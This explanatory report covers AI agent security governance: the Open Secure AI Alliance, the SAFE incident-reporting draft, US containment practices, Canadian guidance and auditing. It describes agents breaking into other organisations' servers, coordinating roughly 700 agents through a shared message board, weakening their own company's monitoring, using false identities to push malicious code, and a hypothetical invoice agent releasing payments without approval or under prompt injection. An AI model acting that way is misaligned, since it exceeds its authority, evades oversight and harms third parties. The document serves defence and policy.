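The alliance started with 37 members, all listed in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, was one of them. Most of the others, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Dell and CrowdStrike, sell software, security or computing equipment. A few, such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, develop AI models, and a few, such as Capital One and DoorDash, are mainly customers.

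NVIDIA explained at length why defenders need open tools but said little about how the alliance would work. The Hacker News found no charter, governing board, delivery schedule or shared code repository, and the alliance's website was still under construction. NVIDIA also did not publish what members had to do, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had assigned engineers to joint projects, offered an existing project, or only lent its name. Several of the contributions in the announcement were older than the alliance, such as Microsoft's MDASH, which uses teams of agents to find software bugs.

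The only new code was NVIDIA's NOOA (NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agent), a research framework that represents a harness as a Python class, which groups data with the functions that act on it. A developer writes some of the functions in ordinary code and leaves others empty for a model to complete while the agent runs. Developers can test and trace the agent with the tools they use for other software. But NOOA can run Python that the model has written, and NVIDIA warns that the built-in checks on that code are "not a containment boundary", so such agents still need a sandbox such as OpenShell.

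The alliance nevertheless grew quickly. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, with Amazon and Visa among the newest, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The longer list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also includes Intel, Mistral, Mozilla, Okta and Samsung Electronics.

Some of the new contributions were more substantial than the first ones. Uber released the main parts of a system that it uses on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day to reconstruct what the agent did, from the prompt to the outcome. Red Hat started a project that translates an organisation's written rules into limits on its agents. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked how anyone would validate code from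 so many contributors and suggested that code signing might help. A signature can show who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but somebody still has to test whether the tool works.

On 2 September, about five weeks after launching the alliance, NVIDIA handed it over to the Linux Foundation. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* describes the purpose as a neutral home for open-source tools, shared standards and defensive practices. The move dealt with the most basic objection, that one company was directing a coalition that claimed to act for a whole industry, but did less to answer the others. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page now has an enrolment form and one proposal open for comment, but lists no board or schedule. It invites members to contribute tools, work with other foundations on standards and help shape guidance for policymakers,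 but a company that did none of these would apparently still be a member.

NVIDIA's own products were still not neutral after the handover. Less than four weeks later, the company launched the Open Agent Safety Platform under its own name, with a separate list of partners.

### The alliance and the platform's partners

Many of the platform's 100-plus partners, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Red Hat, also belong to the alliance, but the two lists differ. The table shows which lists included some of the largest AI and chip companies.

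| Company | Open Secure AI Alliance | Platform partners, September |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Founding member | Listed |
| Anthropic | Not a member | Listed |
| Intel | Member by August | Not listed |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta | Not members | Not listed |
| AMD | Not a member | Not listed |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company stayed out of the alliance because it was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, according to The Stack. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all AI models. This disagreement is about which models developers should release, so it gives Anthropic no reason to avoid NVIDIA's sandbox, which can confine an agent whether its model is open or closed.

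The absence of OpenAI, Google and Meta is harder to explain. All three signed an industry letter in defence of open-weight models on 24 July, three days before the alliance launched, so they had no obvious disagreement with its main message. HotHardware attributes their absence from the platform's list to competition in AI chips, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft designs AI chips too and is on both lists. Any rivalry also didn't keep them away for long, since all three were working with NVIDIA's reference architecture by October.

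Readers can infer even less about a company's obligations from its place on the platform's list than from its membership of the alliance. The listing shows that the company works with NVIDIA's technology in some way, but doesn't commit it to running its own agents inside OpenShell, buying servers with Sentry or telling anyone about an incident.

The gaps in the alliance's membership matter most for incident reporting. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the main frontier developers need to take part and that the industry needs agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. As of December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the alliance's published lists, although their agents had caused the incidents that the alliance cites as its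 reason for acting.

### What members gain

Members have an interest in one another's security. An agent that leaves one company's test can end up on another company's servers, as Hugging Face discovered in July, and the second company may see only the last part of what happened. Julien Soriano, a vice president at NVIDIA, said in August that there had been "very little pushback" from companies asked to share information, but no company had yet been asked to hand over a damaging report.

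The members also have products to sell. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes NVIDIA as using its wealth to increase its control over the software and development tools around AI. Open models benefit the company because organisations that run them on their own premises have to buy or rent processors. Other members' products build on NVIDIA's. Cisco's DefenseClaw, a tool for governing agents, is built on OpenShell, Okta is developing ways for agents inside OpenShell to connect to business applications, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models for cyber defence.

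None of this makes the tools worse, but it gives the members different reasons to want them open. The invoice company would benefit most from a policy it could move to any vendor's runtime, while NVIDIA benefits if everyone's tools work best with OpenShell.

The third interest is political. When the alliance launched, the Trump administration was considering whether to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models like the one Hugging Face had used. NVIDIA asked governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warned that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers. The Linux Foundation went further and asked policymakers not to confuse misappropriation with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. That request has little to do with keeping agents inside their boundaries, though it may be fair.

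The alliance also overstates what the Hugging Face case shows. The Linux Foundation wrote that defenders could analyse the attack and fix the problem only because they had access to open models. As The Hacker News points out, the published accounts show that an open model helped Hugging Face reconstruct the intrusion, but not that the model detected or stopped it. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 raises a different problem, which is that anyone running a model on their own machine can modify or remove its safety controls, because they are just another layer of software.

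NVIDIA replies that attackers can misuse closed models too. One incident can't settle that argument, but the case for open sandboxes and harnesses doesn't depend on it. By promoting these tools together with open models, the alliance has made it harder for a company like Anthropic to support one without the other.

Finally, members may hope to set the rules before governments do. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, sees many of the new AI security initiatives as attempts to establish industry standards ahead of legislation. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that existing state laws on reporting AI incidents cover events of this kind, because those laws apply only when several contested conditions are all met. A voluntary system could give lawmakers a tested model to copy, or give companies an argument that no law is necessary.

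### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September, the day after the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA says more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, and promises to keep the platform open to the whole AI ecosystem. Developers will not have to use NVIDIA's hardware, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026).

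The agreement announced in September still had to be reviewed by regulators. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the promise of neutrality will become the central issue in the American and European antitrust reviews. Hugging Face could favour NVIDIA's chips without requiring anybody to use them, for instance by making models that run well on them easier to find, or by preparing models for them first.

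The purchase undoes some of what the handover achieved for the alliance. The Linux Foundation named Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat as contributors to the draft incident exchange. Once the deal closes, NVIDIA will own Hugging Face, which was the target of the July attack. If an agent running on NVIDIA's platform caused the next such incident, Hugging Face would be investigating its owner's product.

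The exchange could address this with ordinary conflict-of-interest rules, such as counting companies under common ownership as one vote and excluding them from reviews involving their own products. The draft's principles already call for independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings, but no one can rely on that principle without such rules.

### What companies would report

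The alliance published its draft on 4 August under the name Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a way to learn from AI security incidents without assigning blame. Members would send confidential reports, and the exchange would look for controls that keep failing and recommend improvements. It would cover both open and proprietary systems.

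Membership would be open to model developers, companies that use AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and firms that run evaluations. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". Including evaluation firms is sensible, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet. The draft's review questions include whether a partner had invalidated a control that others relied on.

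According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident in which an AI system

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. Operators would have to report incidents regardless of intent. If an agent attacked a real company because it believed it was in a simulation, the operator would still have to report the attack, even if the belief explained it. This rule would have covered Anthropic's incidents.

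SAFE's definitions fit agents that cross a boundary better than agents that do harm inside one. If the invoice agent found a supplier's password in an email and used it to log in to the supplier's accounts, the company would clearly have to report it. If a network rule blocked the login, the attempt might count as a near miss. But if a forged invoice led the agent to draft a payment to a fraudster through permitted channels, none of the three categories would obviously apply. The same is true of agents that weaken their own company's monitoring, as two of OpenAI's did.

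Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Krell argues that the usual system for disclosing software flaws doesn't suit agents. When a model uses access it should never have had, there may be no patch to issue and no flaw to give a reference number. An agent that tests a boundary and fails to cross it leaves even less to publish, although other companies running similar agents would want to know about it.

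For example, OpenAI had warning signs before the July intrusion. If it had been a SAFE member and had treated what its staff found on Saturday 27 June as a near miss, its confidential report would have been due on Thursday 2 July, nine days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The exchange might not have understood the report in time, but an outside reader would have had a chance to question the decision to carry on testing.

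### Evidence and recommendations

After an incident, members would preserve a detailed record. It could include prompts, the agent's steps and tool calls, system logs and settings, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the identities and credentials involved, any human approvals, and a complete timeline.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, compares the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does. This is at odds with NVIDIA's view that the harness is a poor place for a security guarantee. An agent that can change its harness could also change the recording, and the recording may also omit what the agent's scripts do. A record made outside the sandbox, for example by OpenShell's supervisor or a watchdog like Sentry, would be better evidence. The most useful files would contain both records, since a discrepancy between them would be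 a sign of tampering.

TinyFish (2026), an AI company, notes in an unsigned commentary that an event without the records on the evidence list may never become an official incident. A large developer with full logs could therefore end up with a worse public record than a careless one that kept none. SAFE could correct for this by treating missing logs as a failure worth reporting.

Storing the evidence is risky because prompts may contain customers' data and attack logs may contain working passwords, as Hugging Face's did. Members could reduce the risk by replacing stolen credentials before they share anything, keeping the full record themselves, and sending the exchange only what its analysts need.

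SAFE would use the reports to publish recommendations and, where appropriate, reusable tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests default-deny network rules, lists of permitted targets, independent checks that the isolation works, real-time monitoring, and an automatic stop when the limits of the agent's task are uncertain. These controls are familiar, but an exchange could add evidence about how often each one fails in practice and why, which no company can collect alone.

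The alliance's website lists the draft as a request for comments, so anyone can still suggest changes, and gives no date for adoption. Nobody has to report anything until the members adopt it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it is unclear how much support the guidelines will attract from policymakers or AI developers.

### The deadlines and the Medicare breach

The deadlines could shorten reporting delays. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

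SAFE did not exist in June and OpenAI has not joined the alliance, so the draft's deadlines never applied. The table shows when they would have fallen if the breach had happened on 30 June, the latest possible date, and the deadlines had been counted from that day.

| Deadline in the draft | What is due | Latest date for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notice to the affected organisation | 30 June or soon after |
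| 72 hours | Notice to customers of a credible data exposure | 3 July |
| Four business days | Confidential first report to SAFE | 7 July, allowing for a US holiday |
| 30 days | Preliminary public report, when appropriate | 30 July |
| 90 days | Update on repairs | 28 September |

Even on these generous assumptions, at least 63 days passed between the breach and the notice to the government. A preliminary report to the public would have been due a month before that notice.

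The result depends heavily on when the reporting period starts. If it starts when the operator discovers the incident, a company that takes months to discover a breach can still meet every deadline. That may be fair, since a company can't report what it doesn't know, but it rewards weak monitoring. SAFE could require each report to state when the incident began and when the operator discovered it. The exchange could then publish typical detection times, and companies that took months would stand out.

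The wording also leaves room for delay in other ways. The 30-day report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that expects a lawsuit can nearly always cite a legal constraint. The 72-hour notice goes to customers, but the people whose records Medicare holds are not OpenAI's customers. Unless the final text covers such cases, those people would depend on the Australian government to tell them.

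The first deadline would have been the most useful to Australia, because early notice would have let the portal's operators check their own logs, close the route and look for other visitors. OpenAI could have given that notice by phone, without an exchange. The exchange would mainly help operators of similar portals.

### The aviation model

The alliance bases SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to an accident on 1 December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline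 had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

NASA has taken reports since April 1976, and the procedure protects the reporter at several points. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets it out:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish them.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It forwards those reports to the authorities with the names attached.
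3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and sends it back as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, and it removes other identifying details from the report.
4. Analysts study the report, warn the organisations that could fix the hazard, and publish what others can learn from it.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record a violation. But it imposes no fine or licence suspension if the violation was accidental, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years, and if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days.

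The FAA also promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement, except for reports about crimes and accidents. It stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally receives over 10,000 a month.

SAFE has copied the purpose of this system but not yet the protection.

| | Aviation system | SAFE draft |
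|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individuals | Organisations |
| Who receives reports | NASA | An exchange whose governance the alliance has yet to set up |
| Identity | NASA returns the name strip and keeps no copy | Removing identities is a principle without a working procedure |
| Penalties | The FAA waives them for qualifying reports | No protection |
| Serious events | Excluded from the protection | The main subject of the reports |

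Under the draft, regulators and affected parties keep all their legal rights. TinyFish argues that a plaintiff can therefore demand in court the evidence a member preserves to help others. The worry is realistic for AI developers, since California is already suing OpenAI over the July intrusion. A company's lawyers might well advise it to avoid describing events as incidents whenever possible.

The alliance can't create this protection by itself. The FAA could offer its waiver because it imposes the penalties itself, but the Linux Foundation has no power over regulators or courts. Legislators would have to create the protection, or each regulator would have to promise it separately. TinyFish also somewhat overstates what pilots receive by calling it immunity. The waiver covers the FAA's fines and suspensions, but it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

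Copying the aviation rules exactly would still leave SAFE's most important cases unprotected. NASA's system covers hazards and near misses, and it sends accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators have legal powers to establish what happened. The flight recorders in Boitano's comparison mostly belong to the Board's process. SAFE is meant to do both jobs with one voluntary scheme. An agent that breaks into another organisation's servers has caused something much closer to an accident, and possibly a crime, than a near miss.

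It would probably work better to handle near misses separately from break-ins and data breaches. Near misses could go to the exchange, with strong protection for whoever reports them, because nobody has been harmed and silence about them hurts the industry most. Break-ins and data breaches could go to a body that can compel companies to hand over evidence. Victims of those incidents would keep their right to sue, and companies would have much less reason to hide near misses.

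Anonymity will be difficult in either case. With more than 10,000 aviation reports a month, a pilot's account of a misheard instruction could have come from thousands of people. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a report that an unreleased model had escaped from a cybersecurity test would point to one of them even with every name removed.

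## Government practices for containing agents

On 16 October 2026, while the alliance's draft was still open for comment, the US government published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating advanced agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued them together with two security agencies, the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). The title refers to "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The term therefore doesn't imply anything about a system's abilities.

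The practices build on *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to handling computer incidents. They are mainly for organisations that run agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA particularly intends them for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The agents in OpenAI's July tests fit that description fairly well. The agencies say the practices can also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

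### The five stages

| Stage | Practices | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Builds technical controls and gets its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Watches for unexpected activity, and tests and protects the monitors |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserves evidence and shuts the activity down |
| Recover | 7 | Verifies containment before restarting |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Informs affected parties, the government and the public |

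Preparation starts with least-privilege access to information, systems and tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a stricter version from Google, in which an agent's permissions change with its current task instead of staying fixed. Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions work similarly.

The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. An organisation builds a fresh environment for each run and destroys it afterwards, so an agent can't leave a program or message there for a later agent. Disposable sandboxes alone would not have removed the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July, because the board was in a package service that the sandboxes shared. Shared services also need to be rebuilt for each run, or at least regularly.

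The agencies want agents to contact only the network destinations on a strict allowlist, with all of that traffic passing through a monitored gateway. OpenAI's package service acted as a gateway but did not get the scrutiny a gateway needs. An organisation following this practice would have to find every service with its own internet connection and either monitor it as a gateway or disconnect it.

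Operators should also restrict the ways an agent could keep running after they think they have stopped it. The National Law Review reports that the agencies single out copying the model's weights and running a model where nobody monitors it. Either would defeat a control such as Sentry or Control Room, which stops an agent by cutting it off from its usual model.

The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They therefore recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before operators rely on them. They say AI systems should do this only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. This condition matters because the July intrusion began as a test.

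The second practice covers drills, severity scores, and a channel for outsiders to report trouble. Such a channel would not have helped Hugging Face at first, because the company didn't know whose agents had broken in. Before a run starts, senior leaders should see a structured risk assessment and be satisfied that the risk is acceptable.

To detect problems, an organisation first defines what each agent may do and where. It then monitors the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. It can also place canaries, decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. The invoice company could put a fake password in the payroll folder and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Monitors need protection too, because an agent's text may contain an attack on the AI model that reads it.

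The shutdown rules are stricter than most companies' practices. The agencies ask for a policy that covers unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. They want affected runs to stop automatically and the operator to pause similar agents while it finds out whether they took part. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after seeing agents use a shared message board.

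Investigators need evidence that would normally disappear, including the model's weights, its intermediate training versions and the actions that a control rejected. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, as participants in a NIST workshop noted in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The practices also call for humans to verify the key facts, and for cross-checks by models from outside the family that caused the incident. To follow that practice, METR's investigators, who delegated much of their reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, would have needed a second model from another family.

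Before restarting, the operator rebuilds the environment from versions it has verified. It confirms that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permissions and shutdown mechanism work, and replays the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Someone then documents the decision and the remaining risk. A replay might have helped before OpenAI resumed its tests in July, but it can only test what the investigators have understood, and they had not grasped the importance of the message board.

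If the incident happened during training, the repair can make the model worse. A developer that simply penalises a model for mentioning a forbidden plan may teach it to stop mentioning such plans while still carrying them out. The agencies call avoiding this "training-safe recovery".

The reporting practices cover everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. In July that would have included the Modal customer whose application the agents used as a base. After meeting their legal reporting duties, organisations can voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. Under the practices, public disclosure should come as early as feasible, where appropriate, whereas the SAFE draft sets deadlines in days.

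### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures, explicit or implicit, that set the limits of the task or keep the agents under human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

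The US definition of an incident does not require harm. In July, the UK AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs. This rate can't be applied to ordinary products, because the testers allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, one agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Under the US definition, this would still be an incident rather than a near miss, because the agent had already acted outside its task.

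"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. For example, suppose somebody has carelessly left in the invoice agent's folder a key that can release payments.

In the first case, a clerk asks the agent to get forty invoices paid by the end of the day and then goes home. The agent drafts the payments, but nobody is there to release them. It finds the key and releases them itself. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to bypass the clerk's approval. The agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples.

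In the second case, a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions to use the key and pay immediately, and the agent obeys. Security engineers call this prompt injection. The company loses the same money through the same vulnerability, but the agencies treat the action as instructed because an outsider directed it. The company has suffered a cybersecurity incident in which its system was the target, whereas in the first case the AI system was the source.

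The distinction is useful to investigators. After the first case, the company and the model's developer need to find out why the model overrode an approval, since other copies might do the same without an attacker. After the second, they need to find out who wrote the invoice and where else that person has planted instructions. Security teams already have guidance on attackers, but very little on software that exceeds its task unprompted.

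However, the company may not know at first which case it is dealing with. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss a prompt injection. The company sees only forty unexpected payments. In either case, it should revoke the key, stop the agent and preserve the evidence, then classify the event.

Excluding the second case also hides information about the controls and the model. Removing the key from the folder would have prevented both losses, so a company that counted only control incidents would underestimate the value of removing it. If one model obeyed hidden instructions ten times as often as another, a record of control incidents would not show the difference.

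Agents that influence one another are harder to classify. About 700 agents joined the July attack, many after reading messages from other agents. Those messages came neither from OpenAI's staff nor from an outside attacker. Treating the agents' actions as uninstructed makes the most sense, because otherwise the definition might cover only the agents that started the attack.

NIST may eventually cover both kinds of incident in one guide. It plans to update its general incident guidance, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The hidden instruction would fall under Part A and the impatient agent under Part B.

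### Affected third parties and the identity layer

The co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, makes the sharpest criticism of the practices in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Mitiga has a commercial interest in persuading companies to spend more on their own defences, but much of the argument is based on incidents that AI developers have disclosed.

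OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the named victims was training or evaluating an advanced agent at the time. Under the practices, the developer should notify the victims, but there is no guidance for victims on how to prepare for or respond to someone else's agent.

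If a victim learns of an incident late, it may already have deleted the logs that recorded it. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Under such a policy, Australia would have had six days left to save its earliest records, and the three companies would already have lost theirs. TechRadar's contributor therefore advises companies to keep logs for longer and to make sure developers know whom to contact.

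The criticism also covers credentials, because the practices only tell a developer to revoke those it controls. This limit is natural, since OpenAI can't cancel a key that Hugging Face issued, but it leaves a victim exposed until somebody tells the victim which keys to cancel.

The four layers that the agencies tell operators to monitor don't include the identity layer, which consists of the accounts, permission grants and access tokens through which an agent acts on other services. If the invoice company monitored only those four layers, it would watch the agent but not the accounting service's own record of what the agent's account did. That record is particularly valuable because the agent doesn't write it. Participants in the NIST workshop asked for better governance of agents' accounts and credentials, and noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent connected to many services.

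The critic also rewrites the practices as ten recommendations for deployers and potential victims, beginning with a separate, short-lived credential for each agent. Official guidance already gives deployers some similar advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) and its partners released in May, recommends a cryptographically secured identity for each agent and short-lived credentials, according to CyberScoop, and TechInformed reports that it calls for logs of identity and privilege changes. The October practices also refer to a separate report by NIST and CISA on protecting identity tokens. A company that runs agents can combine these documents, but there is much less guidance for bystanders such as Hugging Face.

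Deployers need their own guidance because a developer can't control every installation of an agent, especially when the software is open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites guidelines in which a Chinese government research academy and Tencent Cloud ask deployers to set a security baseline, including least privilege, before putting an agent into use.

### The Canadian recommendations

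Canada's guidance seems closer to what a deployer needs. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has published agent containment recommendations developed by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, reported on 4 December that the recommendations outline how organisations can restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong.

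Both countries' documents combine prevention with preparation for failure. The US practices concentrate on training and evaluation. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes the Canadian ones as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. That flexibility suits the invoice company, which doesn't need the precautions of a laboratory testing cyberattacks. But a company that misjudges its risk will also choose the wrong controls.

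The university describes the aim as keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Both versions of the invoice case are relevant to that aim, because releasing payments is outside the agent's task whether or not the agent is following instructions in a forged invoice.

Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who co-lead the Canadian institute's research programme, signed an international open letter in October that called for strong sandboxes, including airgapping, for models capable of cyberattacks. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* defines airgapping as disconnecting a system from the internet entirely. For the most dangerous tests, this would be much stricter than the US practices, which allow a monitored gateway.

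An airgap would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took in July if it had also cut off the package service. But an airgap would make the invoice agent useless, because it has to reach an online accounting service. The letter's demand and the US gateway can therefore both be reasonable, for different agents.

### What the Accord's auditors could check

On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

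The auditors could work from the ten practices in the meantime. The recommended practices already include having independent outsiders assess an organisation's controls, monitoring and incident detection. Most of the concrete controls are suited to a practical check.

| Control | What an auditor could do | What a pass would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Compare an agent's permissions with its task, then attempt an action it should not need | Whether the agent can do harm with the permissions it does need |
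| Allowlist and gateway | Try to reach an unlisted address, and trace every service with its own connection | Whether the gateway has undiscovered flaws |
| Shutdown | Order an unannounced stop and time it until the last process ends | Whether staff would give the order in a real incident |
| Monitoring | Stage a forbidden action, and try to alter the logs from the agent's account | Whether the monitors would notice something nobody thought to stage |
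| Restart | Read the recorded decision and replay the incident | Whether agents could find a different route |
| Notification | Compare the date of discovery with the date of each notice | How many incidents the company never discovered |

The timed shutdown would be especially informative, because neither OpenAI nor NVIDIA has published an independent test of its advertised stopping time.

How much an audit reveals depends on its terms. METR's agreement with OpenAI after the July intrusion excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, which is the main thing an Accord auditor would need to examine. Because the companies hire the auditors, they may also be able to limit what the auditors see or publish. A useful contract would give the auditor access to live systems and past incidents, and require the company to disclose any limits it placed on the audit. It would also include repeat visits,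 since one change to a network rule can undo a control that passed the week before.

### Voluntary practices, laws and certified products

The ten practices are voluntary, but they may still acquire legal weight. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care. Green also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and demands for evidence in lawsuits.

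That prospect gives companies a reason to follow the practices but, as with SAFE, it may also make them more careful about what they write down. Green advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations so they can keep some findings confidential. This may be sound legal advice, but other operators could learn less as a result.

A binding requirement would specify who must act, by when, and what happens if they don't. A US Senate bill, for example, would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. If it became law, a supplier could no longer decide whether early reporting was feasible.

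In November, Canada, France and several other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" alongside companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, supports the declaration's contents but argues in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it will fail without regulators to follow up.

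Certification only establishes whether a particular version of a product passed particular tests. The ten practices can't be used for this because they mostly describe what an organisation does. OpenShell could supply the invoice company's allowlist, but the company would still have to write the rules, set them to block instead of just log, rehearse a shutdown and tell its suppliers if their data leaked. The agencies also state that their document is not compliance guidance, so a vendor's claim that its sandbox is "compliant" with it gives the buyer very little assurance. A meaningful certificate would need a precise specification and published conformance tests.

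## What a common standard would have to specify

A precise specification would have to cover products from several vendors, because a single action by an agent passes through many of them. Suppose the invoice agent drafts a payment of €4,200 for order 4417. The company manages identities with Okta, runs the agent on one vendor's runtime, analyses logs with another's software, and rents servers that have a hardware watchdog. The vendors have to agree on seven things:

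1. Identity: which agent is asking, and for whom.
2. Tool request: how the harness asks the accounting service for a draft.
3. Policy: how the company writes down that drafts are allowed and releases are not.
4. Decision: which answers an enforcement point can receive, and what each one obliges it to do.
5. Log record: how to describe the draft so that an investigator can find it later.
6. Stop order: how a clerk who sees something wrong can halt the agent in every product.
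7. Hardware evidence: how the server proves that the approved runtime and watchdog are running.

Each has at least a partial candidate, but the candidates come from different organisations, which designed most of them for other purposes.

### Identity and the tool request

The strongest candidate for an identity standard is Cross App Access, which Okta developed. It is now an extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common format for tool calls. A clerk signs in once with the company's identity provider, which checks whether the company has approved the agent's software for the accounting service. If so, the provider issues a signed statement, which the accounting service's authorisation server exchanges for an access token. This lets administrators set the rules in one place instead of relying on each employee to click through a consent screen.

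According to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026), this extension controls who may connect and with what scope, but does not inspect what the agent does afterwards. If the token's scope covers both drafts and releases, the agent can do both. The extension works only if both the identity provider and the service support it, and Okta was the only provider named at launch.

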